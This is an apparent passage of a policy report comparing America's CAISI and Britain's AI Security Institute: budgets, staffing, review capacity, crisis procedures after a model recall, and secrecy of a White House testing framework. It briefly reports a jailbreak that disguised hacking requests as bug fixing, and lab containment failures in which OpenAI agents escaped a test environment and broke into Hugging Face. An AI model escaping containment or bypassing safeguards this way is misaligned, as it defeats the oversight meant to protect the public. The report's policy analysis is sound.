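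Britain's AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66m a year. The science department's spending plan, DSIT (2026), lists £60m for the institute's research and development in 2026–27, £9m less than the year before. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120m into $161m. At that rate, £66m is about $89m, almost six times $15m, and £60m is about $80m, eight times $10m.

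The lower American figure is probably the better guide now. The loan covered fiscal years through 30 September 2026, so unless somebody has replaced it, the unit has lost a third of its money while its work was growing.

Britain's funding is set to rise after this year's cut. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120m. If spread over three years, that would add £40m a year, raising its current budget by two-thirds. The gap between British and American funding is even wider as a share of total government spending. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850m a year to match Britain on that measure.

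CAISI's headcount is harder to establish. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, and Transformer reports that its total staff is over three times the size of CAISI's. IFP's cost model puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000. At that rate, $15m would pay for 43 people if CAISI spent it all on staff, or about 33 after IFP's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing. Both numbers roughly fit Transformer's ratio.

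| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10m, or $15m with the loan | £60m–66m (about $80m–89m) |
| Staff | Perhaps 30 to 45 (estimated from the budget) | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Pay for technical staff | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary scale, more under special rules | Mostly £65,000–145,000 (about $87,000–195,000) |
| Output | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 advanced models tested |

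The counts in the last row are not comparable, so they do not show that CAISI is very productive for its size. Testers can evaluate one model several times, and an evaluation can take an afternoon or a month. UK AISI also did work that the British count leaves out. It built its own simulated networks, and DSIT's annual report, the source of the count, credits it with its first report on trends across frontier models.

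Thorough evaluation requires money for computing as well as for staff. UK AISI warned in July that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI sets aside only about 8% of its staff and overhead costs for computing, or roughly $6m a year. That looks low, given that Mythos Preview's scores on the simulated networks were still rising at UK AISI's token limit.

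### Why experts would take the job

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said the people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty", in which they work in government for a while and then return to industry.

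Pay is clearly part of the problem, but the British experience suggests that it is not the whole problem. UK AISI's top advertised salary is £145,000, which is worth almost exactly the same as $195,200, the maximum on the ordinary American civil-service scale in Washington. The institute has hired more than 100 technical people at or below that level. American AI companies probably pay more than British employers, so the same salary may attract fewer people in the United States. Still, CAISI's first difficulty seems to be that it can afford few staff at any salary.

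UK AISI reaches these salaries by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil-service pay. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. It also offers benefits that companies cannot provide or that cost little: access to several companies' models before release, direct lines to the prime minister's office, freedom to publish and no pressure to ship a product. CAISI can offer early access too, but officials halted its public reports, which a researcher on a two-year tour would value as work to show at the end.

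American law provides some ways around the pay scale. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can pay senior scientists above it, and IFP thinks team leaders will need such pay. CAISI can also borrow staff temporarily from universities and other agencies, though IFP considers this a stopgap. The proposed EPIC Act would set up a charitable foundation for NIST that could fund fellowships. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre instead. Outside organisations run such centres for the government, usually without civil-service pay limits.

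Tours of duty can create conflicts of interest. Most people who know how to get the best out of a frontier model learned it at one of the companies that CAISI tests, and many will want to go back. Rules on which models they may work on can limit the conflict, but they leave fewer people available for each review. Suspicion of people from these companies is harder to deal with. In April the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI after four days, partly because he came from Anthropic, which may discourage others from leaving a company for a government job.

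CAISI has still attracted strong people. In the summer its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. By November the Associated Press was reporting departures.

### Three heads in four months

Chris Fall took over from Burns. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. On 20 July, the Commerce Department confirmed that he had resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary, and the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November it still had not named one, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was doing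 the job alongside his own.

In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to The Information, as cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Information's White House source attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The following month two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

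Critics fear that the White House could alter the unit's findings or tone them down to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others expect the unit to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. That is reasonable, given how little say CAISI had in June.

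The hopeful reading is weakened by a detail in the Reuters story: a senior Commerce official said that Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the unit six months earlier, which would have been around April. If so, the White House was already helping to run CAISI when it recalled Fable 5, and the testers had little influence anyway. Perhaps the two men never really took up the invitation, but a reporting line does not guarantee that anyone asks the testers for their opinion.

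Britain has also moved its testers closer to the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* sets out the transfer of responsibility for UK AISI from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, would become vice-chair and also advise the government's new AI taskforce on security. The institute's leadership has changed too, from an interim director earlier in the year to two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, by November.

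On 29 November the two directors told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) by Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned him there. The institute published the letter on its website the same day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

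So testers can be close to the head of government and still make their advice public. Burnham could not easily have misquoted a letter that anyone could read. CAISI's staff are moving closer to the White House with no permanent director to defend their findings and no recent reports that outsiders could check them against. The critics' fear therefore seems better founded than the hope, although nobody has yet shown that the White House changed a result.

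### How many evaluators?

Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI could keep up with the 90-day reviews that the draft executive order of May allowed for, and cited Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. The average number of reviews under way at once is the number of models arriving each month multiplied by the months each review takes. At two models a month, an average of two reviews would be under way if each took 30 days, and six if each took 90.

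Suppose each review takes twelve evaluators: four for hacking, three for biology, two for safeguards, two machine-learning engineers and a statistician. The body then needs 24 people for 30-day reviews and 72 for 90-day ones.

Companies were releasing models faster by late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 all came out that autumn, and OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 at the end of September, after a reviewer would already have done the work of evaluating it. If smaller and specialised versions count separately, a reasonable guess is twelve models in three months, which doubles every figure.

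These are averages, and releases do not arrive evenly. If they came at random, the number of reviews under way would follow a Poisson distribution. A body staffed for an average of two reviews would then have three or more under way about a third of the time. To cope about 95% of the time, it would need enough staff for four. Companies often release models in response to each other, so the actual bunching may be worse.

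| Models in three months | Length of review | Reviews at once, on average | Evaluators | Evaluators to cope 95% of the time | Yearly cost of the average team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 days | 2 | 24 | 48 | $12m |
| 6 | 90 days | 6 | 72 | 120 | $37m |
| 12 | 30 days | 4 | 48 | 84 | $25m |
| 12 | 90 days | 12 | 144 | 216 | $74m |

The costs use IFP's figures: $350,000 a person, one support worker for every eight evaluators, 10% on top for other overheads, and then 18% for contracts and computing. On these assumptions, CAISI's $15m would barely have paid for the smallest team in the table, leaving almost nothing for its other duties, and $10m would not have been enough.

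Longer reviews seem to need more staff here only because each team of twelve works on its model for the whole 90 days. If a model needs a fixed amount of work, such as twelve people for a month, then four people could do it in three months, and the body would need 24 evaluators either way. A longer review period would also help because staff could put off less urgent work when several models arrived together. The government should therefore work out how much testing a model needs before choosing a deadline that its staff can meet. A body can also save time by testing closely related versions together.

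On the other hand, the table leaves out the people who build the tests. IFP estimates that developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6m a year, compared with $13.7m for running evaluations and monitoring the field. It suggests that CAISI could do most of the building early and then move staff to other work, because tests can be used for many years before they need major updates. That is hard to believe for hacking tests. Models went from solving none of UK AISI's expert-level puzzles to solving most of them in about a year, so the people who build these tests will probably be as busy in the third year as in the first.

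### What Congress has proposed

Nearly every estimate of what the job would cost is several times CAISI's present budget. IFP estimates that a minimal version would cost $26m a year and one that could carry out all its assigned tasks would cost $84m. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a larger body with its own high-security computing, which would cost $155m to $275m to set up and $67m to $155m a year to run. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for at least $100m a year and notes that the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump group, has called for the same. That institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* warns that the government could otherwise fall too far behind the private sector to fulfil its role. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also asked policymakers to give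 CAISI more money.

The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 was $27m, but officials prepared it before Mythos Preview appeared. Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would write CAISI into law and provide $20m a year. Obernolte thinks the unit needs closer to $100m. The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, included that amount, but it stalled because it would also have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept.

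Obernolte tried to amend the smaller bill to include the larger sum. FedScoop reports that he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20m. Both explanations may be true, since sponsors often withdraw amendments they know will fail. Even if the bill passes, it will only authorise the money, which Congress would still have to provide in a separate spending law. In November the Associated Press still put CAISI's allocation at $10m a year.

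### Should the companies pay?

The US drug regulator, the FDA, once had a similar shortage. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies a fee for reviewing their applications. In return, the FDA promised to finish most reviews by a fixed deadline, and it hired about 600 more reviewers. The typical wait for a new drug fell from almost two years to about one by the end of the decade. A company owed the fee whether or not the FDA approved its drug. Congress also had to keep up its own funding, so the fees added to that money instead of replacing it.

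AI developers may likewise accept paying for their own scrutiny if the money buys extra reviewers and a deadline for finishing the review. OpenAI waited 13 days in June without knowing what result would end the wait, and a deadline could be worth far more than the fee to a company in that position.

The usual objection to fee funding is capture, the risk that a regulator may come to serve the industry it regulates. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's drug reviews, and the agency renegotiates the terms with the industry every five years. Deadlines can also do harm. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although the FDA disputed their data.

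Capture would be a greater danger in AI because so few companies would pay. If five developers shared IFP's $84m equally, each would provide almost $17m, and one developer could cut the testers' budget by a fifth if it stopped submitting models. Sexton similarly worries that private auditors could become "rubber stamps" if the companies they check also pay them. A fixed levy on every large developer, set by law and collected by the Treasury, would remove most of the companies' leverage, since none could withhold its share after a bad result. A fee for each review would not do so under a purely voluntary system, because a company could avoid paying by not submitting its model.

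### What money would leave unsolved

Transformer argues that CAISI might still lack the authority to do its job even with a budget like UK AISI's. The recall of Fable 5 supports this. Officials made little use of the testers they already had, and hiring another hundred would not have brought CAISI's head into the phone discussions.

UK AISI also shows the limits of a good budget. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing, and the institute could do nothing about it. Money does not make a body answerable to the public either. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for a reply, and then been offered a date when its members would be away.

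More staff could still have improved the decision in June. A spare team could have measured how much of Fable's hacking ability Amazon's bypass unlocked, which neither side had shown. A unit of about 40 people with other models to review might have had nobody free. Officials might have ignored the result, but a written report from their own testers that the bypass added little would have made the recall harder to justify. Evaluation bodies also tend to gain influence by doing useful work. Ministers have a reason to call UK AISI because it keeps finding weaknesses that the companies missed.

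The cheapest improvements are a permanent director and a basis in law, and both would help the body get more from its budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that under Obernolte's bill CAISI would do much the same as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". He may be underestimating the effect of writing CAISI into law, which the bill would do. An engineer deciding whether to give up a company salary for two years will want to know that the job, and the person who offered it, will last that long.

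## What has to be ready before a dangerous model appears?

Besides hiring testers, a government can do a lot to prepare before it knows which model will worry it. Some of this work takes years and some takes an afternoon, and in June 2026 the US government was missing some of each.

### Access agreements and secure rooms

An access agreement sets out which models a developer hands over, how long before release, whether the safeguards are on or off, and who may see the results. The first American agreements took about nine months, from the announcement of CAISI's predecessor in November 2023 to its signing with Anthropic and OpenAI the following August. Access was not the main problem in June, since according to Anthropic the US government and UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

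The gap was in what should follow the testing. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable, but two days earlier a source close to the company had claimed only that the government did not object. Officials thought Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. An agreement could have required the government to state in writing, before the launch date, either that it had no objection or what its objection was. It could also have guaranteed a retest within a day or two of any newly reported weakness. Lawyers could add such clauses in a few weeks if both sides wanted them.

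Testers outside government have less to rely on. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody has agreed what "adequate" access means. It adds that without a common standard each company has to negotiate alone, which makes it easier for a government to pressure the company.

Secure rooms, where people with security clearances can discuss secret material, are slower to arrange. Building one and getting it approved can easily take a year, and clearing an engineer takes months. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. Officials may have had nothing more to show, but if they held evidence back because it was secret, a few cleared engineers could have examined it in such a room the same afternoon. Instead, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington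 by Sunday, two days later.

Testers also need secure computers for running a model with its safeguards off. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all announced serious containment failures within a few weeks last summer. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Even with experienced engineers, UK AISI took until about the start of October to tighten its systems after its July incident. An agency that starts this work only when a dangerous model appears will probably finish after the model has launched.

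### Tests and scenarios

A test score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, a record of how well and how fast experts do the same tasks. Suppose a test suite has 100 tasks that take an expert eight hours on average, and three experts try each one. That is 2,400 hours of work, or 15 specialists for a month, and the agency has to compete with banks and AI companies to hire them. Since the tasks soon become too easy for new models, the agency has to create new tasks and baselines repeatedly.

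For a dispute like the one over Fable, the agency also needs current scores for the models already on the market. Anthropic published its own comparison 18 days after the recall. Testers who already had those scores could have made one over a weekend.

Agencies also need to agree in advance on the threats they fear. A useful scenario fits on a page and covers who attacks, what the model contributes, what evidence would show that the attack is happening, and which agency leads. Writing one is quick, but getting half a dozen agencies to accept it may take months.

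In June, officials were worried about at least three things. Treasury Secretary Bessent feared attacks on the financial system. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay. After the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. An official also told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that any model at Mythos's level had to wait until the government's own security systems were hardened enough.

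Each worry calls for a different remedy. A bank needs patches, and a suspicious customer needs to be cut off, which Anthropic says it did quickly when asked. The government wanted time to secure its own networks, but *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that agencies' technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to obtain and use Mythos, the best tool for that work. A ban on foreign users did not give them that direction.

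### Who calls whom

Amazon's warning reached the government almost by accident. Its researchers had told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled for another reason. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which partly explains why he called. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, but the government acted only against Anthropic's.

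With a contact procedure, Amazon would have sent the same report to Anthropic and to one government desk. Technical staff there could have tried to reproduce the result before anyone called a cabinet secretary. Each side would have a duty officer, a deputy, and a list of people to try next if nobody answers within, say, half an hour. After each call, somebody would send a note of what the government had asked for. The procedure would cost almost nothing and could be ready in a week.

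In June the two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic had been reachable. Officials said they could not get hold of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, while a source close to the company told Fox Business that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The company had spent ten weeks working with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several security agencies, but none of its many government contacts was obviously in charge.

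The reported 90-minute ultimatum shows how useful a written note would have been. The evidence for the ultimatum is fairly good, though no official has publicly confirmed it. *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, by Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, cites two people familiar with the discussions, and sources close to Anthropic gave Axios and Fox Business the same account.

The accounts also differ on what Anthropic had 90 minutes to do. Axios and Fox Business report that it was told to take the model down, whereas Herrera and Nolan report that it was told to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. In practice there was little difference, because nobody can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes. Even the shutdown took longer than that. Users lost access at about 10 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the formal letter arrived, though Anthropic may have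 spent some of that time reading the letter or arguing.

A sensible deadline depends on the threat. If criminals had already been using the bypass to break into hospitals, 90 minutes might have been too long. Nobody claimed that on 12 June, and the government had time for at least a weekend of testing.

### Steps short of shutdown

Officials who have only one response available will use it in every case. The table lists responses from mildest to harshest, with what each one needs.

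| Response | What has to exist first | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the weakness | A route for sending the full report to the developer's engineers, and someone to retest | Anthropic had a new classifier within 18 days |
| Narrow what the model will do | Filters that the developer can tighten at once | Not used, though probably possible |
| Delay the release | Notice of the launch date and a test that ends the delay | Too late for Fable; used for GPT-5.6 |
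| Verify users' identity | Reliable records of who the customers are | Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality |
| Withdraw the model | A practised shutdown and warning for customers who depend on it | Done in one evening for everybody |

Narrowing what Fable could be used for deserved more attention than it got. When Fable's classifiers block a request, it goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could presumably have made the classifiers stricter for two weeks and sent nearly all security work to Opus. This would have been clumsy. Amazon's researchers had made their requests look like ordinary bug fixing, so a strict filter would also have sent a lot of harmless programming to Opus. But people using Fable for anything else could have kept it.

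To choose between these steps, officials need a measure of how bad a jailbreak is. For software flaws, they already have the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic has drafted an equivalent for jailbreaks, with levels from 0 to 4, that builds on the four criteria it proposed after the recall. Testers score each criterion, and the total sets a minimum level, which they may raise but not lower. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, it is rated level 0 and scoring stops.

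What other tools can already do therefore matters as much as what the model does. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw that month, a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same result would score 0.

Amazon's finding would score 0 by Anthropic's account and near the top by the officials', so the scale would not have settled the dispute, but it would have shown both sides what to measure first. Anthropic has an interest in the scores, so someone else should assign them.

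The clearest failure was in verifying identity. Anthropic confirmed that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address gives a user's rough location, and a bank card shows where their bank is, but neither shows their nationality. Export law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

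Checking passports would not have quickly made the order workable. Anthropic says the recalled model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and a check caught 99% of those, a million would still have got through, and the letter warned of criminal and civil penalties for breaking its terms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised developers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Verifying only the much smaller number of organisations that want a model's most dangerous functions would be more practical. That takes months of ordinary compliance work, which a company can start at any time.

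### Rehearsals and the way back

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a crisis work through an invented one, receiving new information as they go. Two or three months is usually enough time to plan one. The cybersecurity agency CISA ran two with AI companies in 2024 and published a playbook for sharing information the following January. But those exercises concerned cyberattacks involving AI systems, so nobody practised deciding whether to withdraw a model. If officials had rehearsed June's order with a developer, somebody would probably have pointed out that banning foreigners meant switching the model off for Americans too.

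A rehearsal helps only if somebody acts on what it reveals. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic beginning in China. It showed that agencies were unsure who was in charge, and they were still unsure when Covid-19 spread in the US the next spring.

A restriction should include a plan for restoring access that states what result would end the restriction, who certifies that result, and when the restriction lapses if nobody renews it. The June letter gave Anthropic no result to aim for. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On 18 June an Anthropic executive was "very confident" that the models would return in the coming days, but Fable took almost two more weeks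 to return.

The order in which users regain access also needs thought. The government at first restored access only to American organisations, although allied governments had also been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president had told US security agencies to make sure that no company could cut off an AI system their forces depended on. Just Security points out the irony that, a week later, the government made Anthropic do much the same to America's allies.

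### Testing with Britain

The United States and Britain prepared to cooperate before they prepared almost anything else on this list. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum committing their institutes to develop tests together, exchange staff and run at least one joint exercise. By the end of that year, the institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

In September 2026 the White House asked both companies not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing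 the models with partners, and that this had been policy "with every new frontier model".

Anthropic appears to have complied. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British testers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, as the second model Anthropic had not submitted within a month.

The American reason is weak if it concerns testing alone. Giving a model to a few dozen British government researchers does not put it in attackers' hands, and UK AISI had found weaknesses in earlier models that the companies went on to fix. If each country needs 30 days and one has to wait for the other, testing takes 60 days, and a company in a hurry will skip the second round. But UK AISI had paused its most dangerous hacking tests during those weeks, so waiting set it back less than it would have in the spring.

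On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the companies did not immediately comment, but UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. The 2024 memorandum made cooperation possible, but it did not prevent one side from suspending that cooperation with a request to the companies. A better agreement would have let both institutes test at the same time and keep their findings confidential until the developer had fixed the problems.

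### A field that had prepared

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that each company made its discovery separately and told the US government before telling the public. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography.

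NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, developed those standards because of a different worry, quantum computers. In 2016 it invited cryptographers to propose new methods that could withstand one, though nobody had built one at a useful size and some experts doubted anyone would soon. Outsiders spent years attacking the candidates, and in 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke one of them, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024, eight years after it began.

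So when the bad news came, officials knew what to tell people and whom to call, and they didn't have to guess whether the claim was true. On 2 December the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

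The comparison holds only in part. Unlike a weak cipher, a model that can break into banks has no replacement that does the same job. Experts can check a mathematical attack and agree about it, but they are still arguing over what Amazon's bypass unlocked. The companies also chose to keep their methods secret, so officials did not face the hardest decision, which is whether to overrule a developer. The preparation is not finished either. The two companies have only now moved their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

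Post-quantum cryptography is still an encouraging example. Cryptographers agreed that replacing existing encryption would take years and that having a replacement early would do little harm, so they never had to agree on when quantum computers would arrive.

### Building capacity before anyone agrees on the risk

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI make a general argument of this kind, which they call "radical optionality". Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

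1. AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and there is a real possibility of this within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
3. Governments will inevitably oversee a technology this important to national security.
4. Building the capacity to do it well takes years.

If officials wait until the risks are obvious, Winter and Bullock warn, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

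A weaker version of the first assumption would still justify most of the items above. A government that expects nothing worse than better hacking tools still needs a duty officer and a way to retest a model. The fourth assumption is true of secure rooms, experienced testers and good test suites, but not of a contact list or a written plan for restoring access. Nine weeks after Mythos Preview appeared, the government had little excuse for lacking those last two.

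Critics reply that officials will use whatever they have built. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute favours "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and otherwise encourages voluntary standards. In the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight*, he said after the recall that the plan for vetting models was clearly "not voluntary at all". He did not want companies that the government dislikes "having to pull models off the global market" late on a Friday afternoon.

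Suppose an improvised restriction does $1 billion of needless damage and a well-prepared one does $200 million. Leaving aside the cost of preparation and any harm the restrictions prevent, preparing saves money unless it leads officials to intervene more than five times as often. Winter and Bullock implicitly assume that it won't, but Thierer has reason to think it might.

The events of 2026 give him some support. Voluntary testing agreements came in May, but by July *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described the administration as "taking more control over AI releases". The September request is better evidence, since the United States could not have demanded to test first if it had no testers. But the worst intervention, the recall, needed no standing capacity, only an old export law and a letter. Frazier and Rozenshtein also argue that without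 a formal process the government still gets access to models, but through back channels and on terms that change from case to case.

A legal power is the part of radical optionality that Thierer has most reason to fear, because it can keep a model off the market, while a test suite or a secure room cannot. LawAI describes one way to limit that danger, which is to pass a law that stays dormant until a stated condition is met. In its example, export rules for risky models would take effect only once an automated system could identify the models they covered with error rates of no more than 1%, at a cost of no more than $10,000 a model. But an official has to declare the condition met, so a government that dislikes the law can keep it dormant by never making the declaration.

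Cryptography also offers Thierer an example of an expert agency using its position to make everyone less safe. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the National Security Agency had steered a weak random-number generator into a NIST standard, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. NIST kept its expert staff, but it ran its contest for post-quantum standards in public, where anybody could attack the candidates. That allowed two academics to break one candidate, SIKE, before anyone relied on it.

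## How much of the standard can be published?

A government can keep a test secret and still publish the rules for using it. Exam boards do this when they publish the syllabus and the appeals procedure but keep the questions secret. For frontier models, the US administration has withheld both the test and the rules, although EO 14409 requires secrecy only for the test.

### The review in the order's own terms

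EO 14409 gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build two things. In the text published by the White House, the first is "a classified benchmarking process" that measures how well AI models can hack and sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. The second is a voluntary framework for developers, which the order does not call classified. A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

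1. It asks the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. If the model meets the threshold, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets it.
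4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. A developer could therefore follow the order exactly and still not know its launch date.

The NSA's director helps to set the threshold and then decides which models exceed it. Mingyan Liu objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch errors. The order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored.

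The licensing clause states only that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of those against Anthropic ten days later. Under a third clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue for breach of the order if a 30-day review ran to 45 days.

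### What the administration kept back

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

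Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible, which would stop them from submitting a weak early checkpoint. Officials from several agencies run the review. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs all access and limits use even by the developer's own staff. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework expressly does not restrict open models after their release.

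These leaks do not reveal the threshold, the metrics behind it, the rules on who can be a trusted partner or the timetable for a decision. Some of these may not exist, since a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If that is right, publishing the framework would not give developers a usable standard, but it would show Congress that one was missing.

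The public also learned less from the government's unclassified testers after the reported June halt to CAISI's evaluations, which prompted the letter from Senator Budd, a Republican. Assessments of Chinese models kept appearing, so the halt seems to have applied mainly to American ones. But CAISI's report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 included hacking scores for the American models Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison. Since the government has already published such scores, it is hard to argue that they are too dangerous to publish.

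### Letters and a lawsuit

The usual allies of both parties have pressed the government to publish the framework. On the day the companies met at the White House, the Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained of an "unfocused, ad hoc approach" and asked for clear rules (Fortune, 2026). A month later, 28 organisations asked the president to release the framework's standards, requirements and structure, though they accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for national security (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories include the liberal Center for American Progress, the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, whose scholar Adam Thierer opposes approval systems altogether.

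Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) says that the group wants the framework's text, its legal basis, and the terms and participants, but not the classified benchmark or threshold.

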